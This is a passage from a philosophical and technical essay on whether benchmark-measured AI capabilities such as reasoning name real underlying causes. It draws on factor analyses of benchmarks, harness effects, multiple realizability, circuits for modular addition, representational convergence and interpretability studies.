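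In the structural test, Zhu used parallel analysis, a standard procedure, to look for a separate economic factor. This method keeps a component of the real scores only if it exceeds a chance threshold, set by the same component in random data. Sizes are in units of one benchmark's variance, so with twelve benchmarks they add up to 12. The first component was 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Only the first passed, so Zhu found no separate economic factor.

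Release date might have hidden such a factor. Suppose coding and law skills are unrelated among models from the same month, but both improve over time, and release date accounts for half the variance in each score. Across all models, the scores will correlate at 0.5. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for 50.5% of the variance in the first factor. But the average correlation between the benchmarks is 0.79, so a shared trend of this size would explain only part of that correlation.

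Zhu removed the trend by fitting a straight line from release date to each benchmark's scores and analyzing what was left over. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor's share of the explained variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 percentage points was just under the threshold of 15 that Zhu had set, and its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop. Parallel analysis still kept only one factor. Kearns's adjustment for model size had a similar effect, and the same objection applies to both. Newer models have better training, so removing the effect of date also removes real progress, including any in a general capability.

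When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. But so did a test of hard command-line tasks that Zhu had classed as scientific coding (0.82) and a knowledge test that penalizes made-up answers (0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks). So even this factor is not specifically economic.

In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. Zhu derived the factors and equations from four-fifths of the entries and checked the predictions on the remaining fifth, rotating until every entry had been checked. The errors are measured in standard deviations of the hidden benchmark.

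| Information used to predict | Typical error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and size | 0.741 | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
| First factor alone | 0.950 | 11% |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 81% |
| Three factors and details of the model | 0.438 | 80% |

The three factors had a lower squared error than the plain average. The difference was 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055, so it is small but unlikely to be chance. The gain was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for the fourth, τ²-Bench, included zero.

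Both results can be true because the structural test checked whether the economic benchmarks form a group of their own, while the predictive test checked whether more than one number helps to predict them. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, so the extra information isn't specific to economic work. Also, with only 96 entries, a component has to be large to pass parallel analysis, but a smaller one can still improve predictions slightly.

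The gain doesn't show that there are three capabilities, either. A plain average weights all eleven benchmarks equally, whereas an equation with three factors can give more weight to those that resemble the hidden one. These may include the other three economic benchmarks, which stayed in the data. Zhu notes that hiding all four at once would be a stricter test. The poor result for the first factor alone should also make realists cautious, because that factor is supposed to be the dominant capability, yet it predicted far worse than a plain average. Zhu reports that the data don't determine the factor's direction well, a problem that a plain average doesn't have.

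The result also depends on the prediction method. The figures above for the average and the three factors come from ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees. A decision tree sorts models into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether a factor is above 0.5, and predicts a typical score for each group. With these methods, the three factors predicted scores less accurately than the average did on all four economic benchmarks, by 0.23 in squared error for one method and 0.18 for the other.

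A likely reason is that a tree splits on one factor at a time. If the score depends on a weighted sum of three factors, a linear equation can express this with three weights, but a tree has to approximate it by dividing the entries into many small groups, and 96 entries are too few to fill them. The average already combines the factors, so the tree needs to split on only one number. The trees also predicted less accurately than ridge regression when both used the average. If this explanation is right, the reversal shows a weakness of tree methods on small samples and is not evidence for a single capability. But it does mean that several factors predict better than the average only with some prediction methods.

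### The software around the model

Forecasts can also succeed because the numbers describe something other than the model. An agent consists of a model and a harness (or scaffold), which prompts the model and connects it to tools. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks. They tested each model both in Terminus-2, a harness shared by all the models, and in its own company's harness, such as Codex for GPT models.

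With Terminus-2 alone, the first component accounted for 73.7% of the variance. When the team added the companies' harnesses, the first component's share fell to 67.1%, and a second component accounted for 10.1%. The second component separated the two kinds of harness, with all eight results from company harnesses on one side and all eight from Terminus-2 on the other. Changing the harness can therefore move an agent along this dimension without changing the model's weights.

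The model still mattered more than the harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the best and worst models differed by 45 points, compared with 9 for the best and worst harnesses. A realist can reasonably say that the first component mostly reflects the models. However, the eight models ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and such a wide range makes a first component larger.

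It is harder to tell whether a smaller factor describes the model or the harness, the software in which the model runs. If a table lists each company's models only in that company's harness, nobody can separate the effect of the harness from the effect of the model. Many of the scores behind the Epoch index come from outside sources, and Ho and colleagues point out that these sources generally don't use the same harness for every model. Claudiness could therefore partly reflect the harnesses in which people ran Claude. The index would predict equally well in either case, as long as people kept using the same harnesses. A company could find out which explanation was right by moving the model into a different harness.

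Combining tasks into benchmarks also makes performance look simpler than it is. When Shi and colleagues analyzed 5,896 individual tasks instead of 54 benchmark scores, the first component's share fell from 67.1% to 32.0%. Some of this drop is due to chance, because each agent had only three attempts at each task, and averaging over many tasks reduces that noise. But averaging also hides real differences in what agents can do, such as when one agent solves a task that a generally stronger one fails.

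### Forecasts that would favor a cause

A common cause and a stable correlation lead to the same forecasts as long as companies keep building and testing models in the same way. Researchers can tell the two apart only when companies change how they build or test models.

Burnham suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models can't have trained on, and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. In the deep world they should, but in the contingent world there is no reason to expect this, because no developer has worked on that skill. He sees two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the top models do badly also attract more attention, which would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

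Existing results on unfamiliar tasks are mixed. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all benchmarks in the target's category, such as all other mathematics benchmarks, the error did not increase significantly. This suggests that the correlations extend well beyond single subjects. Removing the benchmarks most strongly correlated with the target, whatever their subject, did increase the error. Shi and colleagues used a similar method on their agents, with a typical error of 6 points. But the error was 22 points for ResearchCodeBench, 20 for FinanceAgent and 17 for LAB-Bench, which test specialized work in research and finance. A general capability could still exist and affect these scores, but it would predict them poorly by itself.

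New training methods are another test of whether models have a general capability. Ho and colleagues checked what someone would have forecast in September 2024 by extending the trend in the best models' capability. They chose this date as a hard case. The forecast would have been slightly too low, because companies then began to release reasoning models, which improved faster. This error isn't evidence against a general capability, which need not grow at a constant rate. A change in how scores on different benchmarks correlate would be more serious. If a single capability causes the scores, two models with the same level of it should do about equally well on each benchmark, whether they reached that level through size or through training in reasoning.

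Some evidence suggests that the relations between scores change over time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of the newest third of their models, using three known scores for each model. The predictions were significantly worse when the method had learned from the oldest third of models than from the middle third. But the older models may have been tested on different benchmarks, which would also make them less useful for predicting the scores of new ones.

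The most informative cases would be models built to break the pattern. Suppose a developer spends its whole training budget on tax law. A forecaster who sees the excellent tax scores and relies on past correlations will expect good chemistry scores too. In the contingent world, the chemistry scores will be lower than forecast. In the deep world, they should improve, because the developer can't make a model excellent at tax law without raising the ability behind everything else. Less extreme realists could say that the training improved only what is specific to tax law, which the factor equation allows for. But that reply could excuse every failed forecast unless they say before the training which scores will rise and by roughly how much.

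Current methods already do badly with unusual models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that BenchPress can't reliably predict a model's scores unless the table contains another model with a similar profile, and that its error was about 40 times as large for the hardest model to predict as for the easiest. They built a second tool to estimate which predictions are trustworthy, partly from how much several methods disagree. The median error was 1.8 points for the fifth of predictions it rated safest. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may have a low index and still be very capable in its own field. If a firm needed help only with tax law and relied on the index alone, it could reject the best model for the job.

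## When different mechanisms produce the same capability

Two models can give the same answers but work them out in different ways. A forecast that puts every model on one scale still treats their equal scores as equal capability. Philosophers use the term *multiple realizability* for cases where different mechanisms in different systems produce the same capability. In these cases, realists have to say whether a word like "addition" still names a single thing.

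### Octopuses, money and jade

The idea entered philosophy in 1967 through an argument about pain. Some philosophers then held that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam replied that mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any alien that can feel pain would all have to share that state. The theory was also supposed to cover every psychological state, so it would be false if even one, such as hunger, had a different physical basis in octopuses and mammals. Putnam proposed instead that pain is a *functional state*, defined by how it relates to the senses, to behavior and to the creature's other states, whatever the creature is made of.

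Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to whole sciences. His example was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. People pay with strings of wampum, dollar bills or signed checks, so a physical description covering every payment would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated things joined by "or". Economists can still discover truths about payments, and Fodor expected that psychologists could do the same for mental states.

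Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted the premise and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He compared pain to jade, a word that covers two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece of green jade ever examined turned out to be jadeite, we would have no evidence about the color of nephrite, so "jade is green" would be poorly confirmed despite millions of green samples. Jade is therefore not a proper scientific kind, because a proper kind lets us draw conclusions about unobserved members from observed ones.

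Kim also held that sciences group things by their causal powers, and that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of its physical basis. If the bases in humans and Martians are very different, human pain and Martian pain belong to different kinds, and psychology splits into a separate theory for each type of body. People could still use the word "pain" by shared criteria, but it would not correspond to a single property.

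Different mechanisms don't always have this effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains, temperature is one thing in a gas, another in a solid, and a third in a vacuum, which has no molecules to move. Yet physicists who learn how heat flows between a gas and a metal can apply much of this to other materials. A capability word is more like "temperature" than "jade" if findings about one system carry over to another. Whether they do is partly an empirical question. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* treats it as one, and judges that memory is probably multiply realizable and water is not.

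Suppose two AI models add correctly by different mechanisms. A realist who follows Putnam and Fodor can credit both with the same ability, because each has internal states that play the right role between question and answer. A realist who follows Kim will say that each model contains a real mechanism for adding, but that "addition", like "jade", is one name for two different things. An instrumentalist uses the word to summarize what both models get right, so nothing inside them has to match. "Reasoning" is harder for all three, because people disagree about what counts as reasoning, whereas arithmetic fixes the correct answer to every sum. A follower of Putnam would first have to say what role the internal states should play.

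### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers have looked for such differences in small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two algorithms that networks can learn for this task. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found the "clock" algorithm, which works as follows for 10 + 3:

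1. Place each number on a circle, 30 degrees apart. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.50, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1).
2. Add the angles by multiplying coordinates. The new horizontal coordinate is 0.50 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the new vertical coordinate is 0.50 × 1 + (−0.87) × 0 = 0.50. This point is at 30 degrees.
3. Score each possible answer by how closely its position matches. The answer 1 is also at 30 degrees and scores 1.00. Its neighbors, 0 and 2, score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.00.

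The "pizza" algorithm starts with the same circle but averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which is at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1. But the midpoint is only 0.26 from the center, so the correct answer scores only 0.26. For 7 + 6, which also equals 1, the two points are next to each other, their midpoint is near the edge, and the score is 0.97. If the numbers are directly opposite each other, like 10 and 4, the midpoint is the center and has no direction.

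Zhong and colleagues trained networks on sums modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, in which a component called attention can multiply inputs together. In another, they fixed the attention so that it could only average. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the averaging network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. Both networks arranged the numbers on several circles in different orders, so two numbers opposite each other on one circle could be close on another. When the researchers left only one circle, the averaging network's accuracy dropped to zero for numbers a certain distance apart, while the standard network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance.

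This case resembles Kim's jade example. Someone who had studied only pizza networks might conclude that networks that add give their least confident answers when the two numbers being added are on opposite sides of a circle. They would have good evidence for this from pizza networks, but it would be wrong about clock networks.

However, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later described both algorithms as versions of one, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. They argue that networks do something similar but looser. Each neuron responds to a group of possible answers that lie close together on one of the circles, and the correct answer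 is the one shared by the groups from different circles. They found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler ones without attention. In all of them, the number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. They compare the two algorithms to programs that run the same search procedure but store their data differently.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the two designs lead to distinct circuits (sets of components that together carry out a computation). They studied all the neurons for one circle as a group, across hundreds of circuits, and found that the groups had equivalent shapes in both kinds of network. This supports the view that both designs learn a common algorithm, but the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured when they left each network only one circle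 remains.

Language models raise the same issue with ordinary addition. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) reports that language models do arithmetic with many partial rules. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a number falling within a certain range, and make the answers that fit more likely. For 47 + 35, one rule might raise the probability of answers between 75 and 90, and another might do the same for answers ending in 2. Only 82 satisfies both. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that models place numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the clock algorithm. The helix combines a line for a number's size with circles on which numbers repeat, for example every ten.

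Both teams studied the language model GPT-J, so a difference between models can't explain why they describe addition so differently. The two descriptions may well be compatible. A neuron that favors answers ending in 2 responds to one of ten positions on a circle, so neurons that look like a loose collection of rules when examined one by one could together be carrying out an orderly calculation.

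### Identical behavior, different circuits

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits by size in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. Each network had six memory units and learned to report whether it had read an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

To find the units that carried the answer, the researchers copied memory values from one run into another. Suppose a network has read 101, which contains two 1s, and in a separate "donor" run it has read 100, which contains one. The researchers copy some units' values from the donor run and let the network continue with 010. Without the copying, it would normally answer "odd", because 101 and 010 contain three 1s. If it instead answers "even", the correct answer for 100 and 010, the copied units carried the information.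 The smallest set of units that succeeded in more than 90% of cases had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

The team ran a similar test on small language models, copying the outputs of *attention heads*, which move information between positions in a text. The models had to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Five models had the same design and training recipe and differed only in the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. All were at least about 99% accurate. Each needed two heads at a threshold of 90%, but at 95%, two of the five needed three.

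These counts are modest evidence of different mechanisms. The best pairs of heads succeeded in between 90.5% and 97.5% of cases, so a 95% threshold turns differences in success rate into differences in the number of heads needed. The number of heads also doesn't show what they compute, since three heads in one model could divide up the work that two do in another. And the best pairs are in similar layers across the seed models, with one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10.

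He and colleagues have a stronger, mathematical result. They constructed one system of four units that feed back into one another and another in which signals only travel forward along a chain. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both systems produce each output with exactly the same probability, so repeating the trial cannot tell them apart. They also proved that every recurrent network of this type has a forward-only counterpart with matching behavior at any chosen delay. Test scores can leave a latent variable undetermined in a similar way, but recording a single internal unit was enough to distinguish these two systems with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

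To work out when an experiment can settle a claim about a mechanism, the team uses a quantity they call *information distance*. Take the claim that some pair of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time. Among all the mechanisms for which the claim is false, one would produce results most like those of the real mechanism. The information distance is the average amount of evidence that each trial provides against this closest rival, if the experimenter divides the trials between the available tests in the best way. If the distance is zero, as for the two systems above, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, the expected number of trials is at least

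log(1/α) / D

where D is the distance and α is the accepted risk of endorsing a false claim. If a pair of heads actually succeeds 94% of the time, its closest rival succeeds 90% of the time and D is about 0.0102. With a 5% risk, log(1/0.05) is 3.00, so the experimenter needs at least 293 trials. If the pair succeeds only 91% of the time, the minimum is about 5,200.

The team then audited seven language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters. They registered 223 claims that a certain number of heads was enough for a task, together with the number of trials they expected to need. They certified 220 of the claims, 89% of them within the predicted range. In one family of models, recalling a country's capital took exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in both a smaller and a larger one, though all three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

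The success rate is high partly because the team first searched for heads that worked, ran a pilot study, and registered only the claims it supported. The audits still show that researchers can settle claims about components with a predictable amount of resources, at least in models far smaller than today's leading ones. They don't establish whether those components amount to what people mean when they name a capability.

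### Evidence that models converge

Putnam conceded that evolution might have produced the same physical basis for pain everywhere. He described the eyes of octopuses and mammals as virtually identical in structure, though they evolved separately and from different kinds of cells. Training could similarly lead separate AI models to the same mechanisms. Multiple realizability would then be possible in principle but rare in practice, and realists would have less reason to worry about using one capability word for many models.

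The best-known version of this idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that networks represent data more similarly as they grow, even when some work with text and others with images, which suggests that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A *representation* is the list of numbers that a network computes internally for an input. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh and colleagues tested whether models place similar data points close together. For example, a researcher can find the ten captions that each of two models places closest to "a dog on a beach" and count how many are on both lists.

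*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says researchers disagree about what the representations converge to. Researchers also disagree about how far the convergence extends. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes an "Aristotelian" alternative, in which representations converge only on which data points are near neighbors. After a correction for chance similarity, this local agreement still grew with model size, but the growth in a measure of overall similarity mostly disappeared.

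*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds agreement beyond near neighbors. It compares the networks of links that connect all the data points. The similarity between these networks remained after correction and generally increased with model capacity, but agreement was much weaker when the test also required the distances to match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes such conflicts to stricter and looser criteria for agreement. It also shows that the Aristotelian result could be due to how the correction treats the best match among many layers, so whether models converge overall remains open.

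Other tests suggest that some of the similarity has little to do with a shared model of reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the trained models had a similarity of 0.612, while models with random weights had 0.864. The paper concludes that shared architecture explains a substantial part of the convergence, and that learning makes representations less alike. The score for random weights may partly reflect the inputs, since an untrained network could still represent two questions similarly if they share most of their words. If so, trained models could have learned something in common despite their lower score, but a high similarity score is not enough to show that they did.

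The trained models' representations were most similar in the layers that process the input, before the model computes an answer, and on hard problems that the models tended to get wrong. The models' later processing differed more. The clock and pizza algorithms show how this can happen. Both place the numbers on circles, so their representations would look alike in a test at that stage, but they combine the points differently. Similar representations are therefore weaker evidence for a shared capability than they first appear.

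*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that convergence is real but depends on architecture. Representations of related concepts formed clear clusters in three of the four models tested, while synonyms that look different formed clear clusters in only one. Related words, such as "doctor" and "hospital", often appear in the same texts, so this pattern is better explained by the models learning similar word statistics than by their learning the same deeper meanings. With only four models, this is suggestive at best.

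### Who chooses the level of description

Most of these disagreements concern *grain*, the level of detail at which two mechanisms are compared. A clock network, a pizza network and a stored table of all 3,481 sums modulo 59 are the same if we compare only their answers. The table differs from the two networks if we compare how they represent numbers, because it contains no circles. The clock and the pizza differ from each other if we compare how they combine the two points. Even two clock networks trained from different random seeds will almost certainly differ if we compare their individual weights.

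Whether a state counts as multiply realized can depend on how finely one describes it and its realizations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that philosophers often describe psychological states coarsely and brain states finely. An octopus and a human then both count as "hungry" because of loose similarities in behavior, while small differences between their brains count as different realizations. They argued that this mismatch disappears if one describes both kinds of state at the same level of detail. Putnam's example of eyes has a similar problem. Mark Couch pointed out in 2004 that octopus and primate eyes have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently, so they also respond differently to light. The eyes are virtually identical only on a fairly coarse description.

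In 2000, Lawrence Shapiro turned this into a dilemma for defenders of multiple realizability. A steel corkscrew and an aluminum one pull corks in the same way, so the metals don't count as different realizations. If two devices do work in significantly different ways, there may be little to say about both except that they do the same job. Similarly, if two AI models add by different mechanisms, either the difference doesn't matter to how they add, or the models have almost nothing in common except that they can add.

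The arithmetic cases suggest that models can share an algorithm in a useful sense without sharing every step. Clock and pizza networks give their least confident answers on different sums because they add differently. But if McCracken and colleagues are right, someone who knows the modulus can estimate how many circles either kind of network will use. That claim is more informative than "both can add", and it doesn't hold for a stored table.

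The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1999 that science aims at both breadth and depth, and that no objective rule ranks a more general explanation above a more detailed one. So anyone making a claim about a capability may choose the level of detail, but should choose one that suits the claim's purpose. A firm that only wants correct sums can compare the models' answers. An engineer who wants to know which sums will fail if part of a network is damaged needs to know whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. An engineer who plans to edit individual attention heads needs to know where they are in each model, even if the models differ only in their random seed.

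This freedom has limits. Someone who says that two models have the same capability should describe both at the same grain, and choose that grain before seeing whether the models match. Otherwise, almost any pair could be made to match or differ. The description should also pass Kim's test and let us predict something about one model from what we found in the other.

An instrumentalist may object that if our purposes set the level at which we compare models, they also decide what counts as the same capability. Realists can accept this, because our purposes don't decide whether two networks both place numbers on circles. But they have to give up the idea that "the same capability" means the same thing at every level. This is easier to accept for addition, where researchers have specific algorithms to compare, than for reasoning. If someone claims that two models share an ability to reason,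 we can ask what they would expect of one model after learning something about the other, such as that an irrelevant sentence in a puzzle makes it answer incorrectly. If they would expect nothing in particular, they are comparing only the models' scores.

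## Whether finding a mechanism confirms the capability

A group of neurons that is active whenever a model solves logic puzzles isn't necessarily a mechanism for reasoning. The neurons might respond to the puzzles' format, or carry out a step that almost every task requires. Whether finding them confirms that the model can reason depends on what evidence is needed to treat "reasoning" as the name of a cause of the model's behavior.

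### Four conditions

Together, these conditions seem to be enough:

- The model uses the mechanism across the tasks that the word covers (coverage).
- The model doesn't use the mechanism for everything else as well (selectivity).
- What the mechanism does on a particular question helps to explain whether the model answers it correctly.
- Differences in the mechanism between models help to explain differences in their scores.

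People use the word "reasoning" for syllogisms, legal arguments and working out who moved the car keys. A mechanism that a model uses for only some of these tasks is at most part of what they mean. If the model uses it only for syllogisms, for example, it is a mechanism for syllogisms rather than for reasoning in general.

Requiring selectivity excludes mechanisms that are necessary but too general. A model that can't parse English will fail at written logic puzzles, but it will also fail at recipes. Someone who believes in a single general ability could object that such an ability should affect everything. But then the discovery would support calling the capability "general ability" rather than "reasoning".

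The condition about particular questions is needed for claims like "the model solved this problem because it can reason". If a mechanism works the same way in right and wrong answers, it may be necessary for both, but it doesn't explain why one was right and the other wrong.

The condition about scores comes from Borsboom's causal theory of validity. It matters mainly for benchmarks, which can't rank models by a mechanism that is equally good in all of them.

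### How researchers look inside

A *probe* is a small statistical model that predicts some property of a text from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce while processing the text. If a probe trained on activations for true and false sentences also succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information that separates the two groups. Millière and Buckner point out that this is only a correlation, because the model may never use the information. The information may also not be what the researchers had in mind. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a truth probe that learned from affirmative sentences and failed on negated ones. They add that a truth probe might instead be tracking what experts widely believe, which matches the truth for most sentences.

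*Feature dictionaries* address a different problem, which is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for parts of a model. It has 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, such as texts about Texas. The labelled features let them describe what the model is processing, but the labels are interpretations and the substitute reproduces the model imperfectly.

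*Circuit tracing* maps how features influenced one another and the answer on a single prompt. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes a substitute model built to approximate it. Researchers test the hypothesis by suppressing or replacing features in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. These tests can establish that certain components caused a certain answer.

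*Attribution patching* takes less compute, which makes it more practical for studying many prompts. It compares two similar prompts with different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimates how much each neuron contributes to the difference between the answers. It can rank all the neurons in a model by importance, but it doesn't show what they compute.

### Two-step recall and planned rhymes

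Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. It correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorized this from a similar sentence, but a graph of its computation showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, found using a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The original graph also contained a shortcut that contributed to "Austin" without going through Texas.

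The swap is strong evidence about one answer, since it showed that the Texas step affected what the model produced. It is weaker evidence about other correct answers, which might rely mostly on shortcuts. It is also hard to judge how many tasks the mechanism covers. The graphs for Dallas and Oakland have the same layout, but one contains Texas features where the other contains California features. To count as a mechanism for reasoning, this layout would have to appear in tasks as different as legal arguments and logic puzzles. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces circuits for 50 questions of this kind in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, but all of them are about state capitals.

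Lindsey and colleagues also looked for planning. The model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers injected features for a different final word into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the dictionary may have lacked the right features. So nobody can say how much of the model's rhyming involves planning, let alone how much it plans in other tasks that people would describe as planning.

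The study's best evidence of coverage concerns something much narrower, a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This feature was also active when the model predicted the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The model uses part of its addition mechanism for a task that no arithmetic benchmark would include.

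Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs" and report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These results are enough to refute the claim that the model only ever recalls memorized completions, but not to estimate how often it does anything else.

### Whether reasoning tasks share neurons

Measuring coverage and selectivity requires comparing many tasks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used attribution patching on 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats) and social reasoning (such as how someone feels after losing a competition). For each task, they listed the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most. They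 measured the overlap between two lists as the number of neurons on both divided by the number on at least one.

The overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Disabling one task's neurons did about ten times as much damage within its domain as outside it. In GPT-2, a much older model that can't do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from the three kinds of reasoning, but these were not separate from one another. This makes it less likely that the pattern only reflects shared vocabulary, such as words for feelings in the social tasks.

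These results support selectivity more than coverage. If two lists are equally long, an overlap of 12.9% means that about 23% of the neurons on each list are also on the other. Random lists would share only about 0.1%, but most of the top neurons for one formal reasoning task are not among the top neurons for another. Some of the overlap comes from near-identical tasks, such as the same sums written in digits and in words. A realist could describe formal reasoning as a family of mechanisms with common parts, but these data don't show a single mechanism behind all of it.

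A model can use several mechanisms for one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for different variants of the same task can share few connections, and that a circuit found with one variant may fail to reproduce the model's behavior on another. A standard search can hide this because it returns one circuit that combines the mechanisms and seems to explain the behavior well.

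Han and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly in both versions. Their comparison between tasks therefore can't show why a model gets some questions right and others wrong.

### Explaining right answers, wrong answers and scores

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to connect what probes find with whether the model succeeds. They gave models small branching diagrams, or trees, with up to seven numbered points, and asked for the shortest route between points. While a model wrote its route, one probe predicted how many steps apart two points were, and another predicted each point's depth, its number of steps from the top.

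The distance probe was more accurate when the model's answer was correct. It also improved with the size of the model:

| Model size (parameters) | Correct routes | Typical error of distance probe | Correlation of depth probe with true depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 23% | 1.1 steps | 0.39 |
| 7 billion | 71% | 0.8 steps | 0.42 |
| 14 billion | 89% | 0.6 steps | 0.37 |

The probes don't establish the realist conclusion that models find the route using an internal map of the tree and that larger models have better maps. The depth probe shows no improvement with model size, and the distance probe may be flawed. On a correct shortest route, two points are exactly as many steps apart in the tree as they are in the written answer. A probe that detected only positions in the answer would therefore do well on correct routes and worse on wrong ones, where neighboring numbers may not be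 neighbors in the tree. Routes with an intermediate stop can double back, which weakens the link between distance in the tree and distance in the answer but doesn't remove it.

Erasing the directions the probes had found made the largest model much less accurate. Dawes and colleagues caution that such effects can come from correlated structure in the activations. If the model stores a point's place in the tree along with its place in the answer, erasing one damages the other. The findings were also weaker outside the artificial task. In school mathematics problems, the researchers treated each step of the model's working as a point and used another language model to judge which steps depended on which. The largest model's correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. Models probably represent some hierarchical structure, but the study doesn't establish that a map of the tree explains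 which routes they get right.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, come closer to explaining particular answers. They gave 13 models the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87% in digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. For each model, the researchers found the 1% of units that contributed most to its answers in digits, and measured how much these units contributed to each answer in words.

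When the units contributed little, the model nearly always got the answer wrong. When they contributed more, it was more likely to be right but still often failed. The typical correlation between their contribution and a correct answer was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. One would expect this if the units were necessary but not sufficient for correct sums. For example, a model could misread a Spanish number, add correctly from there, and still get the wrong answer.

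Differences between models are also consistent with this. In English, models whose circuits for digits and words overlapped more were more accurate (a correlation of 0.75). The correlation was 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, though the Italian result could be chance with only 13 models. The models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, however, so size might increase both overlap and accuracy.

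The researchers say they can't infer what the units compute. They found the units by changing plus signs to minus signs, a method that also picks out units that only register whether a problem is addition or subtraction. In one model, uncertainty about the next token accounted for slightly more of the variation in correct answers than the circuit did in English (11.9% against 11.0%) and far more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%). Someone who only wants to predict errors would start with uncertainty, which can be measured without knowing the mechanism.

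### The category comes before the mechanism

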